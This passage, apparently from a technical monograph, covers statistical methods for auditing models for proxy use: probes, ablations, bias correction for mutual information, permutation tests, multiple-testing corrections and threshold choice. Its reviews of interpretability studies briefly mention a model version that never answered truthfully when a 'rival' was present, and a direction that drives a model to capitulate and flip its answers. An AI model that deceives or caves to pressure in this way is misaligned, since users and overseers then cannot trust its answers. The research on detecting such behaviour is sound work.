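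Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an ablation does not show that information is unused, because redundant copies may preserve it, as with the insurer's three age-related conditions. Evidence for redundancy can also be ambiguous. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from early and late layers of Emu3, a model trained on text and images. The accuracy losses across tasks from the two removals had a correlation of 0.97, and the researchers suggest that the layers hold redundant copies. But if either copy could replace the other, removing one should have little effect. The losses could also be similar if a single signal had to pass through both sets of layers. Comparing each removal with removing both would help to separate these explanations.

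### Probes that read a correlate

Zhang and colleagues studied whether training on images affects how models reason about text. In Chameleon-7B, which uses one vocabulary for words and pieces of images, they subtracted the average embedding of the image pieces from the average embedding of the words. They removed this direction from the model's activations while it answered text-only questions.

One task, "navigate", describes a series of steps and asks whether the walker ends up at the starting point. Another asks for the value of expressions such as "True and not False". Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigate from 42.0% to 14.4% but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 percentage points. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Removing the direction at layer 20 made almost no difference to navigate.

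These results show that the effect of removing the direction depends on the layer, but they are weaker evidence that the direction carries spatial information. Navigate has only two possible answers, so a model without information about the walker's position could still get about half the questions right by guessing. An accuracy of 14.4% means the model also gave unusable answers or systematically chose the wrong one.

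A linear probe on the full activation vector distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, so its results did not single out layer 5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to vocabulary, because one task contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains "True" and "and". The probe measured an association with the type of question, which is obvious from the prompt, rather than with the walker's position.

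A narrower probe, which used only the activation's position along the removed direction, also had perfect accuracy at layer 5. The two measures therefore appear to agree at that layer, but the agreement is not very informative. The probe averaged 98% accuracy from layer 7 to layer 15, and it did not outperform probes on random directions by more than 1.45 standard deviations in any group of layers.

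To remove the difference in vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on the navigate questions alone. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, these predicted whether the walker finished ahead of or behind the starting point with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In Emu3, the probe was 90% accurate, although the model answered only 12–18% of the navigate items correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3's errors do not come from a missing representation. But the Emu3 probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, at the start of the network, which suggests that it may have relied on simple cues in the prompt rather than an endpoint the model had worked out.

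A probe that seems to predict a language model's final answer may instead be predicting which candidate answer the model will mention next. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines this in chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Swapping in an internal state from a mention of another candidate often changed the next mention, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

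As a control, the researchers swapped in a state from a different mention of the same candidate, and the next mention stayed the same 98.2% of the time. A random change of the same size also had almost no effect. The original swap therefore changed the next mention by changing the candidate, not by damaging the network. The researchers call the result for final answers exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

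### Information in a form the probe cannot read

In the counting experiment, the object tokens in the middle layers influenced the prediction even though probes could barely read the count from them. The patching results suggest that these tokens carry only partial information about the count. In one test, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into the model's run on an image with one object. The prediction rose to 2 but never reached 3. A token that carried only a signal such as "there are other objects" could raise the prediction without letting a probe distinguish all ten counts.

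The probe may also have been too limited. Huang and Chang trained it on about 750 images, with 768 numbers per token. They used one linear probe for objects at every position in the image, while each patch came from the same position in a matched image. The same amount of data was enough in the final layers, so the count must at least have been harder to read in the middle layers. A nonlinear probe trained on more images could test whether the full count was there in another form.

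Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, another model trained on text and images. At layer 8, the direction with a strong effect under intervention distinguished navigate questions from logical expressions with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. However, the strong effect was measured on a different pair of tasks, one about colored objects and one about who is telling the truth. Removing the direction hardly affected navigate. To show that an influential direction has little association with Z, the auditor needs to measure influence and association on the same tasks.

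### Interventions that damage the network or do too little

Zhang and colleagues studied BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. In the part that handles image understanding, they found a direction that distinguished navigate questions from logical expressions with 73% accuracy, 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. Removing 30% of the activation's component along this direction had no significant selective effect. A stronger intervention, removing 16 directions completely, did lower accuracy, but by more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial tasks (19.7 points).

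The weak intervention may have left too much of the spatial information in place, and the strong one damaged abilities that the researchers meant to preserve, so neither result shows whether the model uses that information. An auditor would need an intervention that removes more of the information without damaging those abilities, or would have to swap in activations from another real case.

The choice of control tasks can also hide damage. In the part of BAGEL that generates images, the intervention lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the main controls. But at the same strength, it lowered scores by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, and by 25.2 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

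An intervention that has no effect can be equally hard to interpret. Before its swapping experiment, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tried to steer the model using gradients. It first tested the method at the point where the model was about to write its answer, where steering should work, but the method changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore treated the steering results as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the answer was unused. Testing an intervention on a case where the auditor already expects an effect is called a positive control.

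In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could read whether a statement was true with 100% accuracy, but small shifts in the activations along the probe's direction had no effect on the answers of two versions of the model. One version never answered truthfully in trials involving a "rival", and it still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength of steering. With 95% confidence, steering therefore raised the rate of truthful answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. However, this rate does not capture changes in the logits that are too small to flip an answer.

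A null result can also come from a badly estimated direction. In Chameleon-30B, a direction calculated from the embedding table had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Zhang and colleagues recalculated it from the model's activations on real images. The new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one, and removing it from the middle layers lowered spatial accuracy by 33.2 points more than control accuracy.

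### Regularized probes and agreement

The way an auditor fits a probe can determine whether it finds an influential direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this for linear regression probes. Suppose the activations vary along several uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on one direction is

w = Cov / (Var + λ/n)

where Cov is the covariance between the target and the activation's position along the direction, Var is the variance of that position, and n is the number of cases. The number λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. An ordinary regression has λ = 0, and a ridge regression has a positive λ.

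A direction unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about the product of their standard deviations divided by √n. Ordinary regression divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so a tiny variance can produce a large weight. Suppose there are 8,000 cases and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.5. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.00011, but its variance is only 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, the two weights become 0.22 and 0.00009.

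Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They found directions that predicted a person's birth year, then moved one person's activation to another person's position along each direction. If the model used the direction, its predicted decade should have shifted toward the second person's. They also used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the results of interventions instead of on prediction.

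| Method | Squared error in predicting the year (standardized) | Squared error of the model's decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe predicted the year best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The ridge probe did almost as well as DAS under intervention. So the two measures agree much better when the probe is suitably regularized.

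However, the prediction errors were not measured on held-out data. With 4,096 activations and 8,000 people, ordinary regression would explain about half of the variance even if the labels were random. Emneby and colleagues also chose the strength of the ridge penalty by its performance under intervention, so some of the agreement with DAS comes from that choice.

Emneby and colleagues' second experiment partly answers the objection about held-out data. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a known random process and had data for every sequence of up to eight symbols. The ordinary probe again predicted the target best and had almost no influence, which sampling noise could not explain because the data were complete. Its directions were at 89.8 degrees to those found by DAS, compared with 28.9 degrees for the ridge probe. They leave open where the small covariances came from.

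Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar instability in a logistic regression probe for Gemma. Its training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every strength of regularization, but the features with the largest weights changed. Of all the features in the top 30 of either the unregularized probe or the most strongly regularized one, only 7% were in both. An auditor who wants to interpret a probe's weights should therefore check whether they stay similar under a different penalty or with a new sample.

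In some cases, a more accurate probe also finds a more influential direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effect of ablating one direction in each of three language models on "flips", in which the model gives in and changes its answer. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behavior, while ablating the one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction with the lowest score predicted flips significantly better than chance, so statistical significance was not enough to identify an influential direction. The researchers do not propose a general cutoff from only three models.

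## Estimating the measures from held-out data

The association of 0.16 and the influences of 0.15 and 0.50 in the running example are exact. Measures computed from a sample will differ from their population values, partly by chance and partly because of a bias that the auditor can predict and remove.

### Why estimated mutual information is too high

Suppose U and Z are independent fair coins and the sample has only two cases. In a quarter of samples, the two cases differ on both coins, so U appears to determine Z and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. In all other samples the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. The errors don't cancel because the estimate is never negative.

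The same bias affects larger samples. The usual "plug-in" estimate of entropy replaces each probability p with p̂, the share of the sample that falls in that category. This estimate is the difference between two terms:

Σ p̂ × ln(1/p) − Σ p̂ × ln(p̂/p)

The average of p̂ over many samples is p, so the average of the left-hand term is the true entropy. The right-hand term is the KL divergence between the sample and the population, which is never negative. The plug-in estimate is therefore too low on average, by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K categories and n cases, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) shows.

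Mutual information is H(U) + H(Z) − H(U,Z). If U has k categories and Z has m, the joint table has km cells, so the joint entropy has the largest downward bias. It is subtracted, so the estimated mutual information is too high:

bias ≈ (km − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(2n) − (m − 1)/(2n) = (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n) nats

For example, suppose U is one of 50 regions, Z is yes/no, and there are 500 cases. The bias is 49 × 1/1,000, or 0.049 nats (0.07 bits). If Z is evenly split and unrelated to region, an auditor would still estimate that region removes 7% of the uncertainty about Z.

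Subtracting this amount gives the Miller–Madow correction. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) applies it to a simulated motor insurance portfolio with three age classes and four levels of claim severity. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is 6/200, or 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

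The correction removes the bias but not the random error. In Bâ's example, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.022 nats, more than twice the true value. A corrected estimate can also be negative, which happens in about two-thirds of large samples when two yes/no variables are independent.

The formula works only if there are many more cases than categories. With 1,000 postcodes, a yes/no Z and 500 cases, it gives a bias of 1.0 nats, which is more than the 0.69 nats a yes/no variable can share with anything. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem in neural networks. When there were few distinct activation patterns relative to the number of cases, the average correction was 0.114 bits, less than the variation between networks trained from different random starting points (0.148 bits). When there were many, the average correction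 was 3.739 bits, and some corrected values were impossible, as low as −3.169 bits. Other standard corrections also failed there, but their failures were harder to notice because the values they produced were possible.

The normalized measure divides the mutual information by the joint entropy, and the biases in both estimates push the ratio up. The auditor should correct each estimate separately before dividing.

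### The permutation test

A permutation test shows whether an estimate is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The auditor shuffles the values of Z among the held-out cases and computes the measure again. Shuffling breaks any link between U and Z but doesn't change how common each value is. Doing this B times gives a null distribution, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

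If 3 of 999 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, p is 4/1,000, or 0.004. The shuffled values have the same upward bias as the real one, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for it.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement of the data, which is one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the shuffles are all distinct and exclude the real arrangement. Without the added 1, p can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that many software packages mistakenly leave it out, and that this often raises the rate of false positives.

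Datta and colleagues describe a test like this in an appendix, but their formula counts the shuffled values that are smaller than the real one. That would be right for a distance, where a small value means a strong association. Their final measure is 1 for a perfect proxy, so the formula gives the strongest proxies p-values near 1. It should instead count the shuffled values at least as large as the real one, and add 1 to both that count and the number of shuffles.

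For mutual information, a large-sample formula can replace shuffling. As Bâ explains, if U and Z are independent and the sample is large, 2n times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example with 50 regions, if U and Z were independent, the estimate would average 0.049 nats and exceed 0.066 nats in 5% of samples, so an estimate of 0.06 nats would not be unusual. De Lozzo and Marrel give similar formulas for HSIC, and use resampling when the sample is too small for these formulas.

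### Why a small p-value does not establish proxy use

Shuffling makes U and Z independent, so the test can only reject "no association". The definition of proxy use requires an association of at least ε, which is a stronger condition. With 100,000 cases and two evenly split yes/no variables, a normalized association of 0.000014 is enough to reject independence at the 5% level, even though it is thousands of times smaller than a threshold of 0.1.

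Datta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they say the test is valid only when ε is 1. That statement also fits a distance, since a normalized distance of 1 means independence. In their final measure, 0 means independence, so the test is valid only for the claim that the association is above zero.

To compare an association with ε, the auditor needs a confidence interval. For mutual information, a 95% interval is approximately

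corrected estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of log₂(p(u,z) / (p(u)p(z))). Bâ shows that the correction does not change the interval's width. In the running example, this logarithm is 0.68 in the 80% of cases where U and Z agree and −1.32 in the rest, so σ is 0.8 bits. With 500 cases, the standard error is 0.036 bits, and a sample that matched the true proportions would give an interval from 0.21 to 0.35 bits.

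For the normalized measure, the standard error in this example is about 0.54/√n:

| Held-out cases | Estimated association | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

With 100 cases, the p-value for independence would be below one in a million, but the interval still includes values below 0.1. The auditor could be sure that U is associated with Z and still not know whether the association reaches a threshold of 0.1. With 500 cases, the whole interval is above 0.1. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the auditor can clear the quantity. If the interval includes the threshold, the auditor needs more data to decide.

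A bootstrap gives an interval for any measure without a special formula. The auditor draws n cases at random from the n held-out cases, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes the measure on the new sample. The spread of the results over a thousand or more repetitions estimates the random error. When U has many categories, each bootstrap sample adds the upward bias again. The auditor should then take only the width of the interval from the bootstrap and center the interval on the corrected estimate.

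Both methods are unreliable when U and Z are nearly independent, because σ is then close to zero and the estimates cluster just above zero. In that case, an auditor can test whether the association is below ε by simulating data with an association of exactly ε and checking how often the simulated estimate is as low as the one from the real data. Many different tables have the same association, so the auditor should try several and use the least favorable result. Datta and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work.

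### How many pairs to draw for influence

Random replacement estimates influence by drawing pairs of cases and counting how often the output changes. Each pair gives 0 or 1, so the estimate is an average of values between 0 and 1. If the pairs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is off by more than α:

Pr(|estimate − true influence| > α) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nα²)

where n is now the number of pairs. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for n gives

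n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²)

| Largest acceptable error (α) | Chance of a larger error (β) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |

Reducing the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many pairs, while reducing the chance of a larger error from 5% to 1% takes only 44% more. The number of pairs needed does not depend on the model or on how many inputs it has.

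Datta and colleagues give the same formula but swap α and β when they explain it, writing that this sample size keeps the probability of an error greater than β below α. An auditor who followed that explanation and wanted an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence would set β to 0.01 and α to 0.05, and draw 1,060 pairs instead of 18,445.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, an influence of 0.5. If the true influence is 0.1, 738 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 instead of 0.05. The inequality also requires the measured values to have known limits. If they run from 0 to R, the auditor needs R² times as many pairs. For squared changes in an output with no upper limit, the auditor can use a bootstrap instead.

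### Pairs drawn from a single dataset

In practice, the auditor draws both cases in a pair from the same held-out dataset. With more pairs, the estimate approaches the influence in that dataset rather than in the population.

In one example, the model is U AND V, V is 1 with probability 0.3, and U's influence is 0.15. In a sample of 200 cases, the share with V = 1 has a standard error of 0.032, so U's influence in that sample has a standard error of about 0.016. A million pairs drawn from the 200 cases would measure the sample's influence to within 0.001, but the sample's influence could still be 0.12 or 0.18 instead of 0.15. An auditor who treated all 40,000 possible pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.0018, which is nine times too small.

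A bootstrap over cases gives a realistic interval. The auditor redraws the 200 cases with replacement, computes the influence from pairs within the new sample, and repeats. Redrawing pairs instead of cases would leave out most of the error.

If there are plenty of cases, using each one only once is simpler. With 1,476 held-out cases, the auditor can form 738 separate pairs. The pairs are independent draws from the population, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the population itself.

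For auditors who cannot run the model, Vannucci proposes training a second model on recorded inputs and outputs, then measuring the second model's sensitivity on separate test cases. She divides the error into one part from averaging over a finite number of test cases and an additional part from differences between the second model and the real one. More test cases reduce only the averaging error, so a narrow interval could still be inaccurate for the real model. Her proof also assumes that the inputs are independent.

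### Chance matches in a large search

The methods so far apply to a quantity that the auditor chose before looking at the data. They do not correct for the chance matches that turn up when the auditor searches through many quantities.

For squared correlation, De Lozzo and Marrel give the formula needed to work out how strong these matches will be. If U and Z are unrelated, the statistic

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

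follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where r is the sample correlation. With 200 cases, about one unrelated quantity in 1,000 has a t above 3.34 or below −3.34. Solving for r² gives

r² = t²/(t² + n − 2) = 11.2/209.2 = 0.053

An auditor who tests 1,000 unrelated quantities on 200 cases will typically find one with a squared correlation of about 0.05, ten times the average for a single unrelated quantity. Yeom and colleagues' study of Chicago's risk scores also found proxies with an association of 0.05, but these could not have arisen by chance among many tested quantities, because the study covered 290,085 people. With that many people, the highest squared correlation among 1,000 unrelated quantities would typically be only about 0.00004.

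Searching also exaggerates real associations. Suppose all 1,000 quantities have a true squared correlation of 0.04 with Z and independent sampling errors. With 200 cases, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.16. The auditor would be right to report an association but would overstate it by a factor of four.

### Splitting the data

The auditor can avoid both errors by dividing the data into three parts:

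1. **Training data**, for fitting the model or probe.
2. **Search data**, for choosing which quantities look like proxies.
3. **Confirmation data**, for measuring the chosen quantities.

Chance matches from the search data will usually disappear in the confirmation data, and the exaggerated associations will fall back toward 0.04. This works only if the auditor looks at the confirmation data once. If the auditor resumes searching after a disappointing result, the confirmation data become part of the search.

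Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step. To use the data more fully, Datta and colleagues suggest dividing it into two parts several times, each time running the detection algorithm on one part and checking its findings on the other. They accept a proxy only if it appears in at least a given number of splits.

Repeated splits show whether a finding depends on one lucky division of the data. But the splits share most of their cases, so finding a proxy in eight of ten splits is weaker evidence than finding it in eight independent tests. If the dataset contains a chance association, most of the splits will contain it too. The auditor should also keep the model's training cases out of every split.

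### Correcting for the number of tests

If the auditor tests 1,000 quantities unrelated to the model's output at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a quantity counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

The smallest possible p-value from a permutation test with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 shuffles for each quantity, or about 20 million altogether. Even with 19,999 shuffles, the real value has to exceed every shuffled one. Software that reports p-values of zero would hide the need for this many shuffles, because zero passes at any significance level.

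Confirming only a few quantities requires far fewer shuffles. If the search data leave ten candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005 in the confirmation data, which 199 shuffles can provide. Alternatively, the auditor can test all 1,000 quantities together by shuffling Z, computing the association for every quantity, and recording only the largest. After 999 shuffles, a quantity passes if its real association exceeds 95% of the recorded values. This method also accounts for overlap between the quantities, which Bonferroni ignores. But quantities with many categories have higher values by chance, so the auditor should first convert each association to a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations above that quantity's average under shuffling.

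A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the quantities reported. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i where

p ≤ i × q/m

then reports the first i quantities. Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate. With 1,000 tests and q = 0.05, the limit at position 20 is 0.001. If the 20th p-value meets that limit and no later one meets its own, the auditor reports 20 quantities and can expect about one of them to be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive dependence between them.

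Controlling the false discovery rate suits an auditor who gives a list of possible proxies to someone who will review each one. The Bonferroni correction is better if a single finding could lead to an accusation against the company.

The same corrections apply to confidence intervals. An auditor who wants ten intervals to be correct together at the 95% level should compute each one at the 99.5% level. Using two measures requires no extra correction, because a quantity has to pass on both. If one measure is really below its threshold, the quantity can pass only if the interval for that measure is wrong.

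### Tests that condition on a third variable

To test whether U is associated with Z given a third variable, W, the auditor can shuffle Z separately within each group of cases that share a value of W, provided W has only a few values. In the moving company example, the auditor would shuffle gender among the applicants who can lift heavy loads, and separately among those who cannot.

This method fails when W is continuous, because no two cases have the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that no other method can fully replace it. Suppose a test for continuous variables wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, however many cases there are, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when U and Z are dependent given W, so it does no better than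 rejecting 5% of samples at random.

Conditional independence is hard to test when W is continuous, because W can contain information in its distant decimal places. In any data where U and Z are dependent given W, someone could change each value of W after the millionth decimal place so that the new digits encode U. The exact value of W would then determine U, so Z would add no information about U, and the two would be independent given W. But the data would look almost the same. A test would have to recognize the code to distinguish the two situations, and there are unlimited possible codes.

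The auditor therefore has to assume something about how U and Z depend on W, for example that the relationships are smooth. Shah and Peters propose predicting U from W and Z from W, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test controls false positives if both predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss dependence that does not make the errors correlated.

Grouping similar values of W also relies on an assumption and can produce false positives. Suppose the moving company records the exact weight each applicant can lift, and warehouse experience depends only on that weight. An auditor who sorts applicants into "can lift 30 kg" and "cannot" may still find that the men in each group have more warehouse experience than the women, because they can lift more on average. Narrower groups reduce the problem but contain fewer cases.

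### Missing or inferred values of Z

When an auditor has to infer Z, errors in the inferred values can make an association look weaker or stronger than it is.

Random errors in the auditor's inferred Z weaken the measured association between U and Z. In the running example, U and Z agree in 80% of cases. Suppose the inferred Z is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to U. U then agrees with the inferred Z in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and the normalized association falls from 0.16 to 0.095. With a threshold of 0.1, the auditor would miss the proxy. If the auditor knows the error rate e, they can recover the true agreement as (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 0.8 when e = 0.1.

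Errors in the inferred Z strengthen the measured association if the auditor infers Z from the same information that the model uses. Suppose an auditor without medical records labels customers as pregnant if they bought vitamins or lotion, and as not pregnant otherwise. The model's condition "bought vitamins or lotion" will match this inferred Z perfectly, giving an association of 1 even if the true association is only 0.16. More data with Z inferred in the same way will not fix this, so the auditor needs the true value of Z for a random sample of customers, for example from a survey, to measure how often the inference is wrong for each value of U.

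Missing values cause similar problems if, for instance, people who decline to give their religion differ from those who answer. The auditor can find the range of possible results by filling in the missing values in the most and least favorable ways. Suppose U is evenly split and 20% of the values of Z are missing, equally often for each value of U. If U and Z agree in 80% of the known cases, the overall agreement could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, and the association from 0.03 to 0.22. To narrow this range, the auditor needs more answers or an assumption about who did not respond.

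### Differences between the audit and later use

A confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the audited population. Datta and colleagues require a representative dataset, but the people a model is used on may change after the audit.

Suppose Z falls from 50% to 10% of cases in the running example, while U still matches Z in 80% of each group. Both measures fall, although the model and its accuracy in detecting Z are unchanged. The normalized association falls from 0.16 to 0.09. The influence of U in the model U AND V falls from 0.15 to 0.12, because U is now 1 in only 26% of cases and so varies less.

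If the auditor knows the new share of each group, weighting the cases can correct for this kind of shift. In this example, each case with Z = 1 gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each case with Z = 0 gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The number of equally weighted cases that would give similar precision is roughly

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

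For 1,000 cases split evenly between the groups, this is 1,000²/1,640, or about 610.

Weighting does not help if the relationship between U and Z changes, as it did for the lender whose second city was less segregated. The auditor then needs cases from the new population.

### The variance of interpretability scores

Researchers often report the influence of a network's components without confidence intervals. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies how much such results vary for circuits, small sets of connections inside a network that appear to carry out a task.

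Patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, gives the connection's exact effect on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its average. With gradient approximations of the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

An average can be reliable even when the values vary between inputs. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error over 1,000 independent inputs is only 1.6% of the average. An auditor who chose one connection in advance could therefore measure its average influence precisely. Choosing a circuit is harder, because a small error can move a connection from just above the cutoff to just below it.

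Méloux and colleagues also repeated the circuit search with different prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
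|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets of prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 connections. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

The difference between the top two rows is puzzling, though. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts from the same source, so the overlaps should be similar if the datasets are the same size. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate the instability here. The choice of connections depends on a sharp cutoff, and bootstraps can be unreliable for such results. The paraphrase figure is also not fully comparable, because it leaves out one of the three tasks.

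Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the different kinds of variation have different causes. Their new method makes circuits more stable when the prompts are redrawn, so some of that variation comes from the search method. Rephrasing the prompts, however, changes the circuit because the model tends to use different circuits for different templates. Averaging over templates would hide this, so an auditor should measure influence separately for each one. A good circuit can also match the full model very poorly on a few inputs. Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because the extreme scores often come from the score's definition rather than a fault in the circuit.

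Redrawing the prompts also does not show how much a result depends on the auditor's method. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the gradient method on one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of them produced circuits with errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but the overlap of those circuits with a typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. An auditor who tried only one version could report a narrow bootstrap interval for a circuit that another, similarly accurate version would not find. The auditor should therefore repeat the search with several methods, then measure the influence of the connections found in common by replacing them in new cases.

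## Choosing the thresholds

The association threshold ε and the influence threshold δ determine which quantities an auditor reports. With lower thresholds, the auditor catches more proxies but also reports more harmless quantities. In the running example, the model U AND V has proxy use when both thresholds are 0.1 but not when both are 0.2.

### Why significance cannot set a threshold

A large enough sample makes even a trivial association statistically significant, so an auditor who reports every significant association may report trivial ones. With 10,000 cases, a correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.003, although it explains only 0.09% of the variance.

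With n cases, the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level is about 1.96/√n. That is 0.20 for 100 cases, 0.02 for 10,000 and 0.002 for a million. If the auditor used this value as the threshold, the same model could pass a small audit and fail a large one, and a company would benefit from supplying as little data as possible.

### Converting a threshold between measures

A threshold has a meaning only for the measure it was written for. Suppose U and Z are yes/no variables, each evenly split, that agree in a share a of cases, where a is at least 0.5. Their correlation is 2a − 1. If h(a) is the entropy of a variable that is "yes" with probability a, then

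normalized mutual information = (1 − h(a)) / (1 + h(a))

Each row of this table describes one level of agreement:

| Squared correlation | Correlation | Accuracy in predicting Z from U | Mutual information (bits) | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
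| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

If an auditor took a threshold of 0.05 from a paper on squared correlation and applied it to normalized mutual information, they would miss every proxy with an accuracy between 61% and 68%.

The table does not hold for other distributions. If U and Z are each true in 10% of cases, a squared correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a normalized mutual information of 0.029 instead of 0.019, and the best prediction of Z is right 90% of the time whether or not U is known. When U has more than two values, there is no general conversion between the two measures. For example, the blood pressure reading from earlier has a squared correlation of 0 with illness and a normalized mutual information of 0.58. In such cases, the auditor can compute both measures for the quantities in the model and see which ones meet each threshold.

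Influence thresholds need converting too. For a yes/no output that is 1 with probability q, the normalized squared change equals the probability of a changed answer divided by 2q(1 − q). A normalized threshold of 0.05 therefore corresponds to changing 2.5% of answers when q = 0.5, but only 0.1% when q = 0.01.

### Rare quantities

Both measures have low maximum values for rare conditions, so a fixed threshold can make such conditions undetectable. Suppose half of a shop's customers are pregnant, and a share q of all customers buy a vitamin that only pregnant customers buy. The squared correlation between buying the vitamin and being pregnant is q/(1 − q), which reaches 0.05 only if at least 4.8% of customers buy it. For the normalized mutual information to reach 0.1, 12.7% must buy it, or about a quarter of the pregnant customers. If the shop has a million customers and 1% buy the vitamin,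 the model could single out 10,000 pregnant women without crossing either threshold.

One remedy is to divide association, as with influence, by the highest value it could reach given how common U and Z are. This raises the 1% vitamin's association from 0.009 to 1.

But rescaling also magnifies chance matches. Suppose a condition is unrelated to pregnancy and is true for five of 1,000 held-out customers. All five will be pregnant about one time in 32, and the condition will then have a rescaled association of 1. A search through 1,000 such conditions would find about 31 apparently perfect proxies. Without rescaling, each would have a squared correlation of only about 0.005.

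The unscaled measures are better for judging how much the model's decisions as a whole depend on Z, and the rescaled ones for judging how the model treats the people who meet a condition. An auditor who cares about both could keep the ordinary thresholds and add a rule for rare conditions, such as flagging any influential condition that is true for at least 50 held-out cases, at least 80% of which have the same value of Z. If Z is evenly split, an unrelated condition that is true for exactly 50 cases would meet the 80% requirement about once in 42,000 tries.

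### A quantile of the null distribution

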